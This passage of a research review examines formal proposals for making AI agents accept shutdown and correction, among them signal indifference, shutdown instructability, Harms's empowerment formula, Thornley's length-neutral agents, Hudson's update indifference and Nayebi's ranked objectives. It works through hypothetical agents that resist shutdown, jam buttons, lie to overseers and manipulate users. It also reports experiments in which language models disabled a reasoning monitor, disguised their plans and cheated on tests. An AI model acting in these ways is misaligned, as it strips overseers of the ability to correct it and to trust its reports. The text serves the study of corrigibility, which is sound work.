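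The later paper shows how this can work for an agent that learns. The agent's builders wire the terminal's signal in as a separate input, which the agent can't use when it predicts the rest of the world. The agent therefore never has to find the button in its learned model of the world. Holtman proves that it has signal indifference from the moment it is switched on, even if that model is still very poor.

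Holtman was less convincing about the rest of the world model. For black-box models, he suggested testing the agent in the conditions where it will work and then keeping those conditions the same. Turner objected that people might not survive the tests, and asked whether keeping conditions the same meant "pausing the world forever". Holtman's example was a paperclip factory with physical barriers, human overseers willing to use a kill switch, and automatic safety systems. Such controls are plausible for a factory but much harder to imagine for an agent that works across the internet.

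The reward function also has to refer to things in the world, such as petrol cars. Holtman acknowledges in the 2019 paper that something built to look like a car might fool the sensors that count cars, but he assumes that the sensors work and leaves the problem out of scope.

Holtman seems to be right on the narrow question of whether an agent can recognise a signal. But the ordinary idea of corrigibility is about people trying to stop the agent, and the signal is a proxy for that. If a rock sets off the signal, the factory loses some production. It is more dangerous if a person presses the button and the signal doesn't change. Holtman explains that the agent is indifferent to the copy of the signal inside its computer but not to the physical terminal, which it may have an incentive to take apart for spare parts. Signal indifference doesn't rule this out, so builders have to prevent it in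 some other way.

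## Can a more demanding definition close the gap?

Signal indifference is a property of the agent alone, so the builders must separately make sure that somebody responsible can reach the button and knows when to press it. Carey and Everitt tried to account for that person with a formal property called shutdown instructability, which depends on both the agent and the human who oversees it. They describe it as a variant of corrigibility.

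### Obedience, vigilance and caution

In this model, the agent makes a first decision. The human then either requests shutdown (H = 0) or lets the agent continue (H = 1). After the agent's second decision, the system either shuts down (S = 0) or keeps running. It counts as shut down only if its subagents have stopped too. Unlike the 2015 model, this one includes the human's own utility, U, with 0 as neutral.

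The definition has three parts:

1. **Obedience:** P(S = 0 given do(H = 0)) = 1. Whatever causes the human to request shutdown, the system is certain to shut down.
2. **Vigilance:** if E[U given what she observes] < E[U with shutdown, given what she observes], then H = 0. The human requests shutdown whenever her information makes it the better option on average. She may also request it at other times.
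3. **Caution:** E[U with shutdown] ≥ 0. On average, shutting the system down doesn't leave her worse off than neutral.

A policy is shutdown instructable if it is obedient and cautious and makes certain that the human is vigilant.

Carey and Everitt's running example is a chatbot rewarded in training for the time a person spends talking to it. It can steer the conversation so that she doesn't ask it to stop, or open a new chat window and carry on if she does. Suppose more conversation is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 to her, she knows which, and stopping is worth 0. A chatbot that doesn't manipulate her and does what she asks is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 to her, and it meets all three conditions. It isn't obedient if it opens a new window, and she is no longer vigilant if it flatters her until she forgets she wanted to leave.

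Caution closes a loophole that lets the chatbot avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose it has persuaded her to keep her only family photographs in its memory, so that she would lose 5 by shutting it down and 3 by letting it talk. She is vigilant when she lets it continue, because stopping it would be worse. The chatbot would obey if she asked it to stop, but she still loses 3.

### Why the three conditions guarantee a benefit

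Carey and Everitt prove that any shutdown-instructable policy is beneficial, by which they mean that the human's expected utility is at least zero. Informally, the argument goes like this:

- In any situation where continuing would be worse for her than shutdown, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient system shuts down. She gets what shutdown gives her.
- In any other situation, continuing is at least as good for her as shutdown. If she lets the system continue, she expects at least what shutdown would give her, and if she requests shutdown anyway, she gets exactly that.
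- Averaged over all situations, she therefore does at least as well as if the system had always shut down. Caution means that always shutting down is worth at least zero.

This proof doesn't use the agent's utility function, so unlike the theorems about shutdown indifference, it also covers agents that don't maximise one. But a guarantee of at least zero is easy to meet. A machine that safely switches itself off as soon as anybody turns it on is shutdown instructable, even though it never does any work.

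### Comparing the definition with the four informal conditions

Obedience requires more than a willingness to shut down. If a loose wire makes the stamp collector's button fail half the time, the probability of shutdown after a request is only 0.5, so the machine isn't obedient until somebody fixes the wire. An agent whose cranes keep running after the button is pressed isn't obedient either, because the cranes are its subagents. Carey and Everitt therefore match obedience to three of the informal conditions: accepting shutdown, repairing safety measures and keeping subagents under control. The match is less exact for repairs, since a broken smoke alarm may not affect whether the system shuts down.

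The condition on manipulation is harder to match. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a shutdown-instructable agent can influence people's moods, preferences and instructions about anything other than shutdown, as long as it does enough good to compensate. Their example is an agent that cures cancer and also manipulates a person into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human might let it continue because the overall result is worth having. The agent could also manipulate her into being vigilant.

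They say that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't use threats, deception or withheld information to avoid shutdown. This seems slightly too strong, because whether the human is vigilant depends on what she can observe. Suppose a crane has a 10% chance of leaking oil into a river. Building is worth 10 to the site manager if there is no leak and −50 if there is one, and shutting down is worth 0 either way. The agent always reports that the crane is sound, so she learns nothing from the report, and letting the agent continue is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. Since this is more than the 0 she would get from shutdown, she is vigilant by the definition even if she never presses the button. Honest reports would let her stop the crane when it leaked, raising her expected utility to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. So an agent can be shutdown instructable and still lie to avoid being switched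 off, provided that the human does at least as well on average as she would with shutdown.

### Behaviour and intention

The 2015 paper says that a corrigible agent must not *attempt* to manipulate or deceive its programmers. A stamp collector that tries to jam its button but drops the screwdriver breaks that condition. It may still be shutdown instructable, because the button works and nobody has lost anything.

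Carey and Everitt recognise that their definition concerns the agent's behaviour and its consequences, while corrigibility is partly about what the agent intends. They think formalising corrigibility directly would probably require a formal account of intention. Soares and colleagues came closer to one by writing their button desiderata in terms of incentives.

A definition based on behaviour is easier to test, because testers don't need access to the agent's internals or have to assume that it maximises a utility function. They still can't test it completely, since the agent has to obey even requests that would never normally occur, and the human has to be vigilant with probability one. Carey and Everitt expect existing methods to fall short of these requirements in some cases.

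The definition also makes the property depend on the particular user. A chatbot might be shutdown instructable with an attentive user but not with one who is half asleep. In ordinary language, it would be odd to call the chatbot less corrigible because its user was tired.

### What if people change their minds?

In 2020, Alex Turner, who had argued with Holtman about the word "corrigible", proposed another property, non-obstruction, which concerns what would happen if people wanted something different. In Carey and Everitt's version, an agent is non-obstructive with respect to a set of possible changes in a person's values and behaviour if, after each of those changes, the person does at least as well as she would have if the agent had shut down.

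Carey and Everitt call an agent "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever that would leave the human better off, whether or not it follows her instructions. They give the example of a chatbot that manipulates the user's request and then does the opposite of what she asks. The two distortions cancel out, so it stops when she would want it to. But if she came to care only about having her instructions followed, the chatbot would be worth −1 to her, compared with 0 if it shut down, so it is obstructive.

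Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance. This partly confirms Michael Dennis's conjecture that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive. Caution isn't part of the equivalence, so a non-obstructive agent can still make itself indispensable.

Turner also defined "policy-modification corrigibility", which measures how much people can change the policy that an AI will follow later. It doesn't measure whether they know enough to redirect the AI well.

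### The assumption that makes indifference sufficient

Carey and Everitt's Proposition 16 states conditions under which utility indifference produces the behaviour they want:

1. Every first decision that is best for normal work, assuming that nobody requests shutdown, leaves the human vigilant.
2. Every such decision also leaves the agent able to obey.
3. Whatever the agent does, there is some chance that the human will request shutdown and some chance that she won't.
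4. Shutting down never has negative expected utility for the human, whatever the agent has done.

If all four hold, and the penalty for ignoring a request is large enough, utility indifference produces a weakly shutdown-instructable policy. "Weakly" means the agent obeys every request that can occur under its policy, but might not obey one with an unforeseen cause.

Carey and Everitt call the first two conditions a "bridging assumption". The argument from "corrigible" to "lets us fix our mistakes" left out a claim of this kind, but here the conditions are explicit premises of a theorem. An engineer can check whether a particular machine meets them. The cranes fail the second condition because the software that is best for normal work can't obey.

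In the operator example, indifferent systems manipulate a person for a small reward. This violates the first condition, because she then fails to be vigilant a quarter of the time. The reward can be arbitrarily small, because the systems need only some reason to prefer manipulating her.

Causal indifference requires less, only that some obedient policy exists, because the agent prepares for shutdown in advance. The resulting policy is fully shutdown instructable, not just weakly so. But the designers still have to assume that an agent that doesn't care about a shutdown request will leave the human vigilant, and the operator example shows that it may not.

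### The cost of vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt also offer an algorithm that always produces a shutdown-instructable policy if one exists. The agent maximises whatever reward its designers choose, but only among policies that are obedient, cautious and keep the human vigilant. The proof is immediate because these three constraints are the definition of shutdown instructability.

Vigilance and caution are difficult to check because both refer to U, the human's true utility. To check whether she should have asked the chatbot to stop, the algorithm needs a measure of how much the conversation is worth to her. Designers who could write down her utility function could build an agent that maximised it, and would have much less need for her instructions. Corrigibility is supposed to help when designers get the utility function wrong. Carey and Everitt accept that an algorithm that needs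 the true utility function as an input "would not be a satisfactory solution".

They hope designers can approximate the two conditions. To help people stay vigilant, AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan. Penalties for large or irreversible effects could make an agent more cautious without a full account of what people value. Obedience doesn't depend on anyone's values, but it requires the agent to have a good concept of shutdown, which is difficult if the agent runs an electricity network or has handed its work to other systems. Shutdown instructability gives these methods a precise target, even though nobody can yet program it directly.

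### Harms's single concept

Max Harms started from the ordinary idea and tried to work towards a formula. According to his MIRI staff profile, *Max Harms*, he has worked there since 2017 and concentrates on "Corrigibility As Singular Target" (CAST), a proposal to build AI systems whose only ultimate goal is to be corrigible. In *0. CAST* (2024), the first post in his series on it, he writes that the most prudent course would be to stop research into more capable AI for now. If people build such systems anyway, he wants them to aim for corrigibility alone.

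Harms believes corrigibility is one simple concept and that the items on the 2015 list follow from it. He thinks studying shutdown separately was a misstep, and compares it to making an animal by growing each organ separately and then joining them. He argues that to be reliably open to shutdown, an agent has to keep people informed, protect their controls and welcome repairs to its flaws, and that an agent that does all this is already broadly corrigible.

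Under his English definition, a corrigible agent "robustly acts to empower the principal to freely fix flaws" in its structure, thoughts and actions, including the consequences of its actions. The principal is the person or group that the agent serves. The agent also tries not to create problems that the principal didn't foresee. "Robustly" means that the agent keeps acting this way even when it is damaged or mistaken, and "freely" rules out an agent that secretly controls the principal's choices.

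Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, illustrate the concept with dozens of short stories. They replace "corrigible" with an invented word, "anapartistic", because they found that language models associate "corrigibility" with distracting ideas such as ethical reasoning. An agent isn't anapartistic if its principal tells it to throw away all the food in the pantry and it gives the usable cans to a food bank. It is anapartistic if its principal tells it to photograph strangers in a public place without their consent and it sets up the camera. In a quiz at the end, they reject "ambivalent to being shut-down or modified" as a definition, so by their account indifference to shutdown isn't what makes an agent corrigible.

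### From power to a formula

Harms's formal measure starts with power, meaning how much the world responds to what a person does. His example is Queen Alice, who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite food 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her careless servants bring what she orders 70% of the time and each of the other foods 15% of the time.

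Alice gets pizza 64.5% of the time and each of the other two foods 17.75% of the time, so her meals are worth 44.5 on average. If she ordered according to someone else's randomly chosen tastes, she would get each food equally often, and her meals would be worth about 13.3 to her. Her power over her diet is the difference, about 31. With perfect servants, her power would rise to about 57.

Now suppose the servants read her body language and always bring her favourite food, whatever she orders. She eats pizza every day, but her power is zero because her orders have no effect. This distinguishes Harms's idea from giving people what they want. Carey and Everitt's strange chatbot fails a similar test.

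The general formula is:

power(x) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)]

Here x is the person's environment, including whatever the agent has done to it. To calculate power, we draw two sets of values, v and v′, at random from a fixed distribution that favours simple values. In both terms, the person really holds v′, but we judge the outcome by v. The outcome is d if she acts as someone with values v would, and d′ if she acts on v′. Power is high if the outcomes people get fit the values they act on, even when those aren't the values they hold.

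An agent's policy, π, is empowering if it gives the principal more expected power than π₀, the policy of doing nothing:

empowerment(π) = E[power under π] − E[power under π₀]

An agent that maximised only empowerment might brainwash people if that gave them more power. Harms therefore multiplies it by a similarity factor:

score(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V given π), P(V given π₀))

V stands for the principal's values. The factor sim is 1 if V has the same probability distribution under π as under π₀, and it approaches 0 as the two distributions grow apart. Harms called the score "corrigibility", but "value-preserving empowerment" is a clearer name.

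For example, a policy that raises the principal's power by 40 and doesn't affect her values scores 40 × 1 = 40. A policy that raises it by 60 but changes her values enough to halve the similarity scores 60 × 0.5 = 30, so the agent prefers to leave her values alone. But a large enough gain in power can outweigh the loss of similarity. If the second policy raised her power by 100, it would score 100 × 0.5 = 50, and the agent would choose it.

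### The warnings that came with it

Harms wrote in 2024 that his formula was "assuredly wrong" and listed several reasons:

- It penalises any change in people's values, including changes that they would welcome. An agent might avoid discussing the history of philosophy, or might brainwash the principal to undo what she had learned from it.
- Nothing in it makes the agent behave safely if its picture of the world is mistaken.
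- It doesn't reward the agent for warning the principal about outcomes she has failed to foresee, or tell it what to do if she dies.

Scoring the agent over time also causes problems. With a single instruction, the agent waits for the principal to ask for shutdown and then shuts down. But if the score is an average over many moments, the agent may refuse, because shutting down would leave the principal's future selves without an agent that obeys them. It may also keep following an old command to make paperclips after the principal has changed her mind, because the moment when she gave the command still counts toward the average.

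He concluded that making such formulas central to training a highly capable AI would be a "grave mistake". Engineers could only approximate them, and he thought people were more likely to spot a subtle failure in a concrete example than in an equation.

### A minus sign

In 2025, Harms found a much worse flaw in his formula. It subtracts the value people get when they act on what they really want, so an agent can increase people's measured power by making that value very low.

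For example, Alice's favourite food might be either pizza or cake, with equal probability. She values her favourite at 1, the other food at 0 and poison at −100, and her servants can tell her real tastes from her body language. Obedient servants always bring what she orders. Treacherous servants bring poison if she orders her favourite, and otherwise bring what she orders.

| Servants | Average value when she orders according to v | Average value when she orders according to v′ | Power |
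|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 1 | 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Treacherous | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−100) = −49.5 | −100 | −49.5 − (−100) = 50.5 |

The treacherous servants score about a hundred times higher on the formula because they obey Alice in the imaginary case where she orders something she doesn't want. In real life she usually orders what she wants, so they usually poison her. The similarity factor doesn't correct this, because they never alter her tastes.

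Harms considered deleting the subtracted term, but an agent that maximised what was left might favour typical goals whenever an instruction was unclear. If most goals benefit from more power, it might gather power until somebody clarified the instruction. He decided to keep the formula only as a warning. He had discovered the flaw in the formula while working through a toy problem for a reader. He admitted that none of the researchers who had read his work seemed to have noticed it, and that few people had checked the mathematics.

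A few months earlier, Potham and Harms had proposed training models on a formula of this kind. In one of their five suggested methods, designers would write a formal metric for corrigibility (the paper cites Harms's 2024 work) and use it to reward agents for how they treated simulated principals. The most successful behaviour would then become training data for language models. Potham and Harms called this a research agenda and reported no results.

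Harms's flaw shows why the method is risky. In a simulation where the agent can only bring pizza or cake, it can't poison anyone, so the formula may appear to work. A more capable agent with more options could find the treacherous policy, and training would reward it for following that policy. A different metric might not have this flaw, but designers would need a reason to trust it in situations they hadn't simulated.

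Harms also lost confidence that an almost corrigible AI would help people correct it further, a hope that *0. CAST* and the posts that followed it had relied on. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) criticises this idea and quotes both his version and an earlier one. Harms came to agree that the idea obscures how brittle the process could be. Two agents can behave almost equally well but have very different designs, so turning one into the other may require large changes that go wrong.

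### Is there an exact formula to find?

These failures don't show that the task is impossible. Harms still holds that if corrigibility is a real concept, some mathematical function measures it. He also warns that an explicit metric can keep people from noticing a better, similar concept.

The goal of such a search would be what the alignment researcher John Wentworth calls a concept's "true name", a mathematical formulation that keeps its intended meaning even under strong optimisation. Suppose we want to stop an AI from revealing a secret number, which is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. Requiring its messages to have zero correlation with the secret isn't enough, because the AI could send the number's square, which is uncorrelated with the secret but still reveals whether it is 0. Mutual information measures everything that one quantity reveals about another, so requiring it to be zero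 would ensure that the messages reveal nothing about the secret.

Value-preserving empowerment clearly isn't the formula that captures corrigibility. Somebody may still find a better one, as people did for information. But the comparison with information only works if corrigibility is a single concept, and other researchers think intuitions about it vary too much for that.

Harms has encountered this disagreement. After another researcher suggested that shutdown alone best reflects corrigibility, Harms asked whether avoiding manipulation was part of corrigibility, part of exploring safely, or something else. A reader took Harms's own definition to mean that an agent should do what its principal wants. Harms replied with an example in which he wants his future self to enjoy exercise but doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons. He thought a corrigible AI would follow his instructions,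 while the reader's AI might manipulate him into enjoying exercise. The reader thought the AI should ask Harms to clarify, but Harms still didn't consider that design corrigible.

People could settle this kind of disagreement by agreeing to formalise Harms's concept and giving other concepts different names, but that wouldn't remove the difficulty about manipulation. Carey and Everitt handle it by referring to the human's true utility, and Harms by comparing the human's values with what they would have been if the agent had done nothing. Another reader told Harms that he, the reader, was confused about what human values are, and therefore about what it means not to manipulate them. He worried that a collection of examples would contain a "hodgepodge" of different ideas about manipulation. Harms agreed that designers would have to start with a hodgepodge, and suggested choosing cautious, uncontroversial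 examples from a small set of familiar tasks.

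## What does a proof cover when the problem is made narrower?

Manipulation is so hard to define that several researchers have set it aside, wholly or partly, and defined the rest of the problem precisely. Some study only shutdown, while others study changes to an agent's goal. They disagree about whether to call the result "corrigible".

### Agents that don't care how long they run

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) addresses a narrower problem than the 2015 paper did. As Thorstad summarises it, the narrower problem keeps the desiderata that the agent shut down when the button is pressed, leave the button alone and otherwise do its job, but drops the one about subagents. Thornley calls such an agent "shutdownable" rather than corrigible.

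He proposes training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories, a property he abbreviates to POST. A trajectory is one complete course of events, and its length is the number of time steps before shutdown. In his sense, an agent prefers an option if it reliably chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. A stamp collector with POST prefers ten albums to nine if it shuts down on Friday either way. It has no preference between filling ten albums by Friday and filling a hundred by Sunday.

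Thornley argues that an agent with no preference between running for different lengths of time wouldn't choose at random whether to resist shutdown. A competent agent is never certain how long it will run, so resisting shutdown and allowing it both leave every length possible, and only the probabilities differ. He compares the agent's situation to an ice cream shop where a wheel picks your flavour. If you don't care which flavour you get, you won't pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel. Similarly, the agent won't give anything up to make one length more likely. Thornley calls this condition Neutrality, and "length neutrality" is a more specific name for it.

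Suppose an agent cares only about paperclips and realises that people want to shut it down. If it allows this, it has a 90% chance of stopping after one step with one paperclip and a 10% chance of lasting two steps and making three. If it resists, it makes one fewer paperclip in either case but is more likely to keep running, with a 10% chance of stopping after one step with none and a 90% chance of lasting two steps and making two.

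Allowing shutdown produces 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 paperclips on average, and resisting produces 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so an ordinary maximiser resists. A length-neutral agent compares the options separately for each length of time it might last. Allowing shutdown produces one paperclip instead of none if the agent lasts one step, and three instead of two if it lasts two steps, so the agent allows shutdown.

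### How often is resistance costly?

Thornley proves that a length-neutral agent never resists shutdown when resisting is costly, as long as it never picks an option when it prefers another. Resisting is "costly" if, for every way of resisting, there is a way of allowing shutdown that the agent likes at least as much at every length and more at some length. The theorem doesn't establish how often resisting is costly. Thornley's answer is "Almost always, I think", because resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could use for its goal.

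One exception is an agent that builds its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. The agent gives up nothing by blocking the button. Thornley recommends having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident. An agent might also build machines that resist shutdown. He thinks this is less likely than it sounds, because an agent can easily copy itself, and its copies would be length neutral too.

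A harder exception arises when staying on is evidence that the agent is powerful. Suppose the agent expects to make ten paperclips if it resists and lasts two steps, because success would show how capable it is. Allowing shutdown is still better if the agent lasts one step, but resisting is now better if it lasts two, so length neutrality doesn't settle the choice. Thornley expects agents in this position to put very little effort into resisting. In his example, low-effort resistance raises the chance of lasting two steps only from 10% to 10.01%.

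He also derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, to make the agent useful. The agent adds up the utility it expects at each possible length and ignores how likely each length is. For example, it could put $1 in a user's account now, or invest and add $3 at the next step if it is still running. Depositing the $1 now scores 1 + 1 = 2 across the two lengths and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

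The same rule favours resistance when staying on is evidence of power. If utility is the number of paperclips, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4, while resisting scores 0 + 10 = 10. Resisting using fewer resources scores 11, because Thornley assumes the agent would then expect 11 paperclips, so the agent chooses that option.

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Rubi Hudson objects that Thornley's agents treat a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. The agent would invest even with a 1% chance of running long enough to collect the $3, giving up a guaranteed $1 for an expected three cents.

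### Measuring neutrality and usefulness

*The shutdown problem* had already suggested a training method that gives agents less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. Thornley, Roman and colleagues developed a reward function for this in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024). Cullen, Garland and colleagues continued the work in *Towards shutdownable agents: Generalizing stochastic choice* (2026). Some of their tests used small simulated worlds where an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the game longer. Thorstad reports that the trained agents scored close to the maximum on two measures, Neutrality and Usefulness.

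This Neutrality is not the condition in Thornley's theorem. It measures how randomly the agent ends up with one length or another:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(length) × log₂ Pr(length)

With two possible lengths, the score is 1 if they are equally likely and 0 if one is certain. In the first paperclip example, allowing shutdown gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and resisting gives 0.1 and 0.9. Both score about 0.47, so this measure can't distinguish allowing shutdown from resisting it. A high score in the coin game shows that an agent chooses at random between lengths it controls. We need the rest of Thornley's argument to conclude that the agent would allow shutdown.

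Usefulness compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of the same length. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100. An agent that picks a length at random and then plays perfectly gets the highest usefulness score, but it collects 50.5 coins on average instead of the 100 available in the long game. Thorstad calls this kind of loss a "safety tax". He notes that Cullen and colleagues recognise their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

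The training is meant to cause some of this loss, since an agent that always extends its own running time could also have a reason to resist shutdown. The loss is harder to justify when the users would prefer the longer game.

### Shutdown in stated circumstances

Thorstad sets deception and repairs aside. He also narrows the problem by requiring the agent to obey shutdown requests, and not try to prevent them, only in stated circumstances. He is mainly interested in circumstances where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

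A stamp-collecting AI that ignored its shutdown button on every ordinary day could meet these conditions. The conditions suit Thorstad's question of whether the difficulty of shutting AI down supports concern about existential risk. An engineer who wants to stop a crane would need to choose different circumstances.

Thorstad uses the narrower problem to examine an earlier theorem of Thornley's. According to the theorem, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if the button stays unpressed will reliably prevent the button from being pressed. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button in itself, only about the results.

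Thorstad points out that the theorem doesn't cover an agent that has been asked to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request could likewise persuade an agent that carrying on is dangerous, and an agent that respects people's preferences would care whether it was defying a request. An argument from the theorem to a catastrophe must also assume that the agent will be badly confused about what people want or largely unconcerned about it.

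Thorstad makes a similar objection to a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have performed perfectly in training. He replies that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one. So proofs that shutdown is difficult need bridging claims just as much as proofs that an agent will allow shutdown.

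### A goal that accepts updates

Hudson applies the word "corrigible" to goals. A goal is corrigible in this sense if making it immune to updates sent through designated channels would never change which actions are best, so the possibility of an update gives the agent no reason to act differently. "Update indifference" is a suitable name for this formal property, which also covers shutdown.

Hudson's method can give almost any goal this property. It begins by letting the agent refuse any update free of charge. This sounds dangerous, but an agent that can simply ignore its button has no reason to spend time covering it. The method then replaces the agent's reward with:

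R = Q(action, refusing updates) + δ if the agent accepts updates

Q is the total reward the agent could expect under its original goal if it took the action and refused any update. The agent's actual reward, R, is Q if it refuses the update and Q plus a small bonus, δ, if it accepts. The agent receives R as soon as it chooses and cares only about that immediate reward, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal for later.

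The table applies this to the stamp collector, which can leave its button alone or cover it and lose an album. As before, the chance of a press is 0.5 if the collector leaves the button alone and 0.1 if it covers the button. The bonus is 0.1.

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Value after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone and ignore a press | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the button alone and obey a press | 5 | 10.1 |
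| Cover the button and ignore a press | 9 | 9 |
| Cover the button and obey a press | 8.1 | 9.1 |

Under its original goal, the machine leaves the button alone and ignores it. If the designers forced it to obey the button, it would cover the button. After the transformation, it leaves the button alone and obeys it.

Hudson proves that the transformation produces update indifference for every goal that doesn't place value on which goal the agent has. If the world responds only to the agent's actions and not to its goal, the agent also performs as well as it did before the transformation, until the first update signal.

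Some of the remaining gaps are familiar. The reward doesn't discourage tampering that has no downside for the agent, so Hudson advises builders to give tampering at least a slight downside. An agent might also block updates as a side effect, or do serious damage before anyone can send an update. An extension penalises the agent for creating other agents that lack the property, but it relies on the designers knowing which actions would create them.

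### Which updates count?

Hudson's definition depends heavily on the word "designated", which replaces an earlier reference to "proper" updates. In one simulation, an agent on its way to a target can meet two kinds of tile that may shut it down, one designated and one not. Each kind has a button that disables it. The agent is meant to disable the undesignated kind and accept shutdown from the designated kind.

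That makes sense if the undesignated signal comes from an intruder. But suppose the official terminal has failed and an engineer reaches for the power cable. An agent that stops her can still have an update-indifferent goal, even though it is resisting correction by someone responsible for it. The bridging claim must include the assumptions that the right people control the designated channels and that the channels will work when needed. Hudson acknowledges that updates could also change an AI's goal from a broadly beneficial one to one that serves private interests.

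In the simulation, the transformation usually produced the intended behaviour, while the other training methods almost never did. Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could complete only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it noticed a plan to cheat. When Hudson told the models to pass the tests and that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73.4% of the time. When Hudson described the transformed goal instead, that rate fell to 1.0%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%.

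The models still cheated 92.2% of the time. This is consistent with the definition, which covers updates but not honest work. The experiment also tests how models respond to a prompt describing the goal, not how an agent trained to have that goal behaves.

### Five ranked objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, includes more of the ordinary idea. His agent plays a version of the off-switch game in which neither player can see everything and the agent can send messages. It has five objectives, in order of importance:

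1. **Deference:** it waits for approval instead of acting or switching itself off.
2. **Access to the switch:** it doesn't change the chance that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness:** every message it sends is true.
4. **Limited side effects:** its actions have little effect on how well a range of other goals could be met.
5. **Task reward:** it does its job.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these objectives, with weights chosen so that task reward can't outweigh safety. Suppose task reward runs from −1 to 1 and the smallest penalty for a side effect is 0.5. Weights of 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1 then satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Truthfulness has a weight of 6 and scores +1 or −1, so lying lowers the sum by 12. The agent could gain at most 7 by lying, 5 from smaller side effects and 2 from its task, so it tells the truth.

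Nayebi proves that in a single round, the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch as it was, sends only true messages and minimises side effects. Within those limits, it does its task as well as possible. The rules of the game shut the agent down if the person refuses approval, so builders have to make sure a real machine would stop too.

The formulas also differ from the ordinary meanings of the words. An agent that sends no messages gets the highest truthfulness score, so it could fail to report an oil leak without lowering its score. The formula for access to the switch penalises any change in the chance that the switch works, even an improvement, whereas under the informal conditions of 2015 the agent should repair a faulty switch. If a loose wire makes the switch fail half the time, the formula penalises the agent as much for fixing it as for loosening the wire on a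 switch that always works.

The result for many rounds applies only to very short-sighted agents. The discount factor, γ, is how much the agent values a reward one round later compared with the same reward now. Nayebi requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where B is at least the sum of the first four weights. The margin for side effects is always smaller than the fourth weight, and B is more than four times that weight, so all three margins can be large enough only if γ is below 1/9. But people worry about resistance to shutdown mainly in agents that plan ahead.

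### When a partial list becomes the definition

In the January 2026 workshop version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi's definition headed "Corrigibility" is a paraphrase of the five button desiderata, as is the definition in the 2025 version. For games with many rounds, Nayebi then defines a policy as "corrigible" if and only if it meets four conditions based on those desiderata.

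Soares and colleagues offered that list only as a minimum. It leaves out repairs and most deception, though Nayebi's third objective partly covers deception. If the list is the definition, any agent that meets it is automatically "corrigible". Anyone who wants the agent to report an oil leak or mend its switch still needs the bridging claim, even though this definition seems to make it unnecessary.

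Nayebi distinguishes satisfying his property from producing a good outcome. He proves that an agent can satisfy the single-round desiderata and still leave people worse off on average. To rule this out for his own agent, he adds two conditions from shutdown instructability: that people are vigilant and that shutdown is safe.

### A signal in place of an objective

A builder can't calculate most of these objectives exactly and has to estimate them. This creates a second gap, between the formal objective and the signal used to estimate it. For deference, Nayebi suggests using the log-probability of a stop token, a marker that ends a language model's output. For truthfulness, he suggests factual accuracy on questions like those in the TruthfulQA test.

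A high stop-token probability means the model is likely to end its message. Suppose a user tells an agent to stop deleting files. The agent replies that it has stopped and ends its message, but a script it started earlier keeps deleting them. The stop-token probability is high even though the agent hasn't done what the user asked. It could also be high for an agent that abandons a harmless task, although the formula for deference gives that agent −1 for switching itself off.

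Nayebi's theorems allow for error. In the single-round game, the chance that the agent acts without approval, shuts itself down, lies or causes side effects is at most C × (planning error + 4 × estimation error), where C depends on the weights. With the weights above, C is 3.2. If the agent plans perfectly and its estimate of its total utility is never wrong by more than 0.01, the chance of failure is at most 12.8%. If the estimate can be wrong by 0.1, the limit is 128%, which gives no guarantee because a probability can't exceed 100% anyway.

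The paper's abstract describes the error in each objective as mean-squared error, a kind of average, but the theorem uses the largest error across all possible histories of the game. An estimate could be accurate on average and badly wrong in the rare case where a script keeps running. Testers can measure the average error on their own examples, but the largest error may occur in a case they never tried.

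Nayebi treats the remaining work as an ordinary machine-learning problem of collecting enough data and generalising from it. This may be reasonable for truthfulness, but more data about when messages end won't show whether an agent waits for approval. In the workshop version, Nayebi writes that the results "do not constitute a turn-key solution for current LLMs" and presents the framework as a guide to what researchers should estimate.

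Hudson's method has a similar gap, because a neural network would usually have to estimate Q. Rewarding the network for accurate predictions could lead it to steer the agent towards actions that are easier to predict. Hudson suggests having two networks compete, which would remove this incentive.

### The case for narrowing

An exact claim is much easier to correct than a general promise that an agent "accepts correction". Because Thornley states precisely when resistance leaves the agent worse off, Christian Tarsney and Ryan Greenblatt could suggest situations where the condition fails, including ones where staying on is evidence of power. Thornley could then work out what his agent would do in them.

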